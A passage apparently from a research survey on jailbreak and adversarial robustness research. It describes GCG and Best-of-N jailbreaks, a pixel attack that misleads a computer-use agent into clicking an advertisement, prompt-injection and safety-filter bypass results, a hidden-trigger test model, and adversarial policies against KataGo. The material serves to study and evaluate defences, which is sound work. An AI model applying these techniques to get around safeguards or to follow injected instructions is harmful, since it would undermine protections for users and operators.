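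Separating control from data is harder for these agents because the planner has to write its program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. The resulting programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. They say the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. It is based on 109 tasks, of which the agent solved 62 with five attempts and 31 with one.

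An attacker can't add steps to such a program, but she can mislead the model that reads the screen. Foerster and colleagues changed the pixels of an advertising banner so that this model gave the wrong position for a button, and the agent clicked on the advertisement. The click was part of the plan, so control-flow integrity did not prevent it. A second model that checked the first one's answers did not prevent it either, even when the researchers set it to raise many false alarms. A policy would also have trouble, since the same click command can close a notice or open a hostile site.

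### Adversarial policies in Go

Researchers have also studied attackers who may do anything the rules of a game allow. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker's goal was to win, and like any other player, the attacker could only place stones or pass. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and KataGo did not learn between games.

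An attacker might beat the Go program KataGo simply by being the better player, which would reveal no particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore also checked whether strong human players, who lose to KataGo, could beat the attacker. Even amateurs could defeat their attacking programs, so those programs were not winning by being better players overall.

The researchers trained each attacker in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using that copy's network to predict its replies. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a rule that KataGo could not pass until passing was safe, which stopped the trick completely and left KataGo about as strong as before. They repeated the training against this defended version and got a different attacker, which lured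 KataGo into letting a large ring of its stones be captured. In the table, search is the number of steps KataGo spends exploring future moves before each turn.

| Attacker | KataGo version | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early passing | Original | None | 99.9% |
| Ring capture | With the passing rule | None | 100% |
| Ring capture | With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% |
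| Ring capture | Original | 10,000,000 | 72% |

With 4,096 search steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search made the attack less reliable but did not stop it. The ring attack also worked against other leading Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

Go avoids most of the difficulties of other threat models without a norm. The rules define every permitted action and the final score decides the winner, so nobody has to judge what an image shows or whether a reply is harmful. KataGo had also learned by playing against itself, which is a form of adversarial training. The defences were still too narrow. The passing rule stopped only the attack it was written for, and Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained after KataGo's developers trained it against the ring attack.

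## Should research on language models return to bounded problems?

Unlike Go, chat has no fixed rules, so researchers who study jailbreaks have to choose between the open-ended problem that developers face and a narrower one with clear rules. In early 2025, two groups independently argued that jailbreak research was repeating the mistakes of research on adversarial images, and that mistakes are harder to detect with language models.

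### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues call the norm ball a toy problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. They argue that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate, so another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. Two of the group, Carlini and Tramèr, spent years breaking defences for image classifiers.

Harm is hard to define. If a model answers a request for bomb-making instructions, the attack succeeded only if the instructions are of some use, and people without expertise have trouble judging that. Early studies just searched the reply for set phrases. The attacker is also hard to define. She may use role play, bury the request in a very long prompt or spread it over several messages, and if the model's weights are public she may retrain it. Two papers can report jailbreak success rates for attackers who have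 almost nothing in common, whereas two papers on images would at least state a norm and a perturbation budget.

Finding the worst attack is harder too, even when researchers replace harm with something simpler. One of the best-known automated jailbreaks, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), only tries to make the reply begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". It adds about 20 tokens to the request and keeps swapping them for others that make this opening more likely. According to Nasr and colleagues, the usual settings take 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short string. An attacker can only swap words whole, so the gradient is just a rough guide to which swap will help, and people who try things by hand still often do better. (Carlini and Tramèr worked on both papers, so they are not independent sources on this point.)

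Evaluation is harder because the language models that judge the replies make mistakes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with people's majority votes on 596 replies. Three general-purpose models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, depending on the model. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed these judges' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time.

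Judges can also make attacks look too strong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from a team that includes Schwinn, collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People rated 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22% (the paper seems to have swapped its two percentages). The team then tested four other judges on a balanced selection and found that they did little better than guessing. The selection left out plain refusals, which should be easy to judge, so the result covers the replies that an evaluator would have counted as successful attacks but does not describe judges' accuracy on replies in general.

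These errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. Suppose that the model never gives a harmful reply and that the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, independently each time. The chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate and the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

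Closed models pose another problem because their owners can change them without telling anyone. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that GCG strings computed on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. Some companies soon updated their models to resist these strings. Schwinn and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether the models became more robust or the companies added a filter for that kind of text. No one can repeat the original experiment on a version that is no longer available, either.

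### Two proposals for clearer research

Rando and colleagues want each paper to state whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, and want reviewers to judge it accordingly. A paper that demonstrates an attack on a widely used product can be valuable without a precise definition of harm if the danger is clear. A paper that tries to advance understanding should address a formal problem on which researchers can compare methods and build on earlier results, as they could with the norm ball.

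They add that if researchers can't make progress on carefully limited problems, they have little hope of solving the broader ones. This seems too strong, because developers can sometimes avoid a problem that nobody knows how to solve. For example, CaMeL sets an agent's tool calls before the agent reads untrusted text, which limits the damage from prompt injection without making the underlying model more robust.

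Schwinn and colleagues say more about what the limited problems should be, drawing mainly on historical evidence. Adaptive attacks defeated more than 50 defences published at leading machine learning conferences, often with standard methods that already existed when the defences appeared. Researchers learned this because image models were small and public, and the tests had fixed rules. Experiments on language models cost much more, and their results can depend on details such as how text is split into tokens. Schwinn and colleagues therefore doubt that outsiders will check defences for language models as thoroughly.

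Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve of them. That result counts against the prediction, but their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it shows little about what researchers with small budgets can do.

Schwinn and colleagues also point to benchmarks that count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even when a model's developers never trained it to avoid doing so. Such a model loses points for a design choice, although no attack has changed its behaviour. They would score each kind of harm separately and start with simple ones. For example, a program can check whether a reply contains a slur, so the test needs no judge.

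They also suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The evaluator knows that a successful prompt exists, so if an attack doesn't find one, its search has failed. This restores a check that researchers lost when they moved from images to chat models. Also for reliability, they want academics to work mainly on open models, with shared leaderboards, and ask companies to keep fixed versions of closed models available for research.

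### Objections and replies

Some researchers welcome the move away from bounded problems because the field has finally taken up real security. They could define toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a short prefix, but see little reason to study limits that attackers don't face. Rando and colleagues agree that real attacks are worth studying, but consider attempts to cover every attack without rigour "neither scientific nor likely to be productive". *A Coin Flip for Safety* supports their view with evidence that some apparent advances in realistic attacks came from errors by the judge. However, a realistic problem can still be precisely defined, as in AgentDojo, where ordinary code scores attacks on agents. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are more rigorous, though they take a lot of work to extend and still depend on simulated environments.

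Researchers can also leave the attacker's words unrestricted and measure her effort. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow from computer security the idea of a work factor, the amount of computation needed to break a system. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses before it succeeds on half of the requests. A defender might then be satisfied with making attacks require too much computation to be worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard and would not call a defence secure if an attacker could break it in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

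A different objection is that forbidding an output should be easier than classifying correctly. An image classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a chat model only has to avoid explaining how to build explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless. Defenders have also tried to recognise forbidden requests from a model's internal activations, much as earlier researchers tried to detect adversarial images, but stronger attacks defeated both. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded on every request they tried against circuit breakers, a prominent defence of this kind. Ehghaghi and colleagues later found that some categories of harm took up to about five times as much computation to elicit as others from the same model, which suggests that it is hard to forbid every category reliably.

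Companies may not need a perfectly robust model if they surround it with filters and monitoring. Schwinn and colleagues find this promising because a filter can recognise the content of a chat model's reply, while a classifier's one-word answer gives it almost nothing to examine. Rando and colleagues agree that layers have protected users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret. Nasr and colleagues bypassed several detectors at once and concluded that stacking them is useful mainly against unsophisticated attackers.

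Evidence from 2026 gives reason for caution about layered defences but doesn't settle the matter. *Claudini* (2026) tested attacks on a safety filter, a public OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. New search methods got up to 80% of 40 dangerous requests past it, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. However, the attacker had the filter's weights, which a company can keep private, and would still have had to get past the model behind the filter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that tests before release regularly miss failures, so organisations have to decide how much risk to accept with incomplete evidence. Layered defences may be enough where an occasional failure is tolerable, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how often a determined attacker would get through.

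The most optimistic objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think newer models may generally fail less often on average, but they see hardly any improvement in security against the worst attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a related assumption, that later stages of training make a model safer. They attacked four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, allowing up to ten attempts per request. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests that succeeded.

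| Training stage | GCG | Another model rewrites the request | Fixed templates, such as role play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After imitating example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After learning from preferred answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The final version was much easier to attack than the version trained only to imitate example answers. In another model, Qwen3-4B, safety training reduced the success rate of rewritten requests from 98% to 75% but raised that of GCG from 36% to 67%.

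Larger models did seem to resist attack better. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success on a model with seven billion parameters as on one with half a billion. But each step of the attack takes roughly 14 times as much computation on a model 14 times as large, so most of the difference comes from running the larger model. These were all small open models, and an automatic judge scored the replies, so the results don't refute the claim about successive commercial models. But they show that later training and larger size are not enough to establish it.

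### Does progress on a bounded problem predict progress on the open one?

The two sides most need evidence on whether a better score on a bounded test usually means that unrestricted attackers do worse. If it does, researchers can work on the bounded test and expect the gains to carry over. Otherwise, they may spend another decade on a test from which developers learn little. On images, gains within the norm ball brought only small and uneven gains outside it.

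Bounded tests do have an advantage for chat models that they lack for images. Let $P$ be a limited set of prompts, such as a harmful request preceded by at most 20 tokens of the attacker's choice. With $V^*$ for all texts, $M$ for the model's reply and $F$ for the forbidden replies,

$$\exists\, x' \in P:\ M(x') \in F \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \exists\, x' \in V^*:\ M(x') \in F.$$

A failure on the bounded test is a real failure, because this argument, unlike the necessity argument for images, doesn't depend on an unchanged label or on special access to the input. The argument doesn't cover the hidden-key test, because revealing the key harms nobody. It also supports no conclusion about a model that passes.

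Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, looked for cheap tests that predict the results of expensive ones. Their expensive test combined six published attacks, which made 727 attempts at each of 300 harmful requests on 33 open models, or more than seven million attempts. It took about 29 minutes of computing per request on a leading chip of the time. They compared it with three tests that take seconds:

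- sending the request unchanged
- writing the first words of a compliant reply for the model
- using gradients to adjust the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which resembles an attack in a norm ball

Across model families, sending the unchanged request produced the ranking closest to that of the compute-intensive test, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The other two tests reached 0.79 and 0.90, and Beyer and colleagues considered the gradient test the better of those two overall. These results are encouraging for tests that need little compute, although the test with the highest correlation involved no attack.

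The study also predicted the success of a fixed set of automated attacks, with no people adapting them to each model, and mostly used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Beyer and colleagues tested one model at different points in its training with circuit breakers, and the low-compute tests tracked its improvement well. Nasr and colleagues' stronger attack later succeeded every time against that kind of defence. So a low-compute test can correctly predict which of two models better resists ordinary attacks, even if neither resists a determined attacker.

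*Claudini* offers evidence from the attacker's side. Its researchers had AI agents write and improve programs that searched for 15 tokens that would make a model output ten randomly chosen ones. The task was purely formal and unrelated to harm, and measuring success required no judge. The agents developed their methods on three small models. The researchers then used the best method for prompt injection against a different model with 70 billion parameters, which its developers had trained to ignore injected instructions. The method succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded on 82% after tuning.

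This is the kind of progress Schwinn and colleagues hoped for, because work on a simple, measurable problem produced a better tool for testing a defence. The second task was still fairly simple, since the attacker knew the model's weights and only had to make it output the word "Hacked". The result also concerns attacks, so it doesn't show that doing well on a formal task means a defence will resist a person with a new idea.

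Defenders have also begun to return to bounded problems. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes a certificate against an attacker who may insert, delete or replace a limited number of tokens. Like randomized smoothing, the method takes a majority vote over many altered copies of the input, in this case prompts with parts removed. Such a certificate could cover a short string of gibberish, but not an attacker who rewrites the whole request. Schwinn and colleagues themselves note that people broke most leading models just by rephrasing requests in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed.

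A more direct test of the disputed prediction would start with one model and train several versions to do increasingly well on a bounded test. Skilled people and adaptive search programs would then attack every version without restrictions, and people would label the replies. The versions would have to answer harmless requests equally often, because a model that refuses more will look more robust on both tests. Researchers should also check whether the bounded test predicts the outcome better than sending the requests unchanged, since that method did best in Beyer and colleagues' comparison. If people eventually break every version, success rates will all reach 100% and hide any improvement, so the study would also need to record how long each break took, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their injury classifier.
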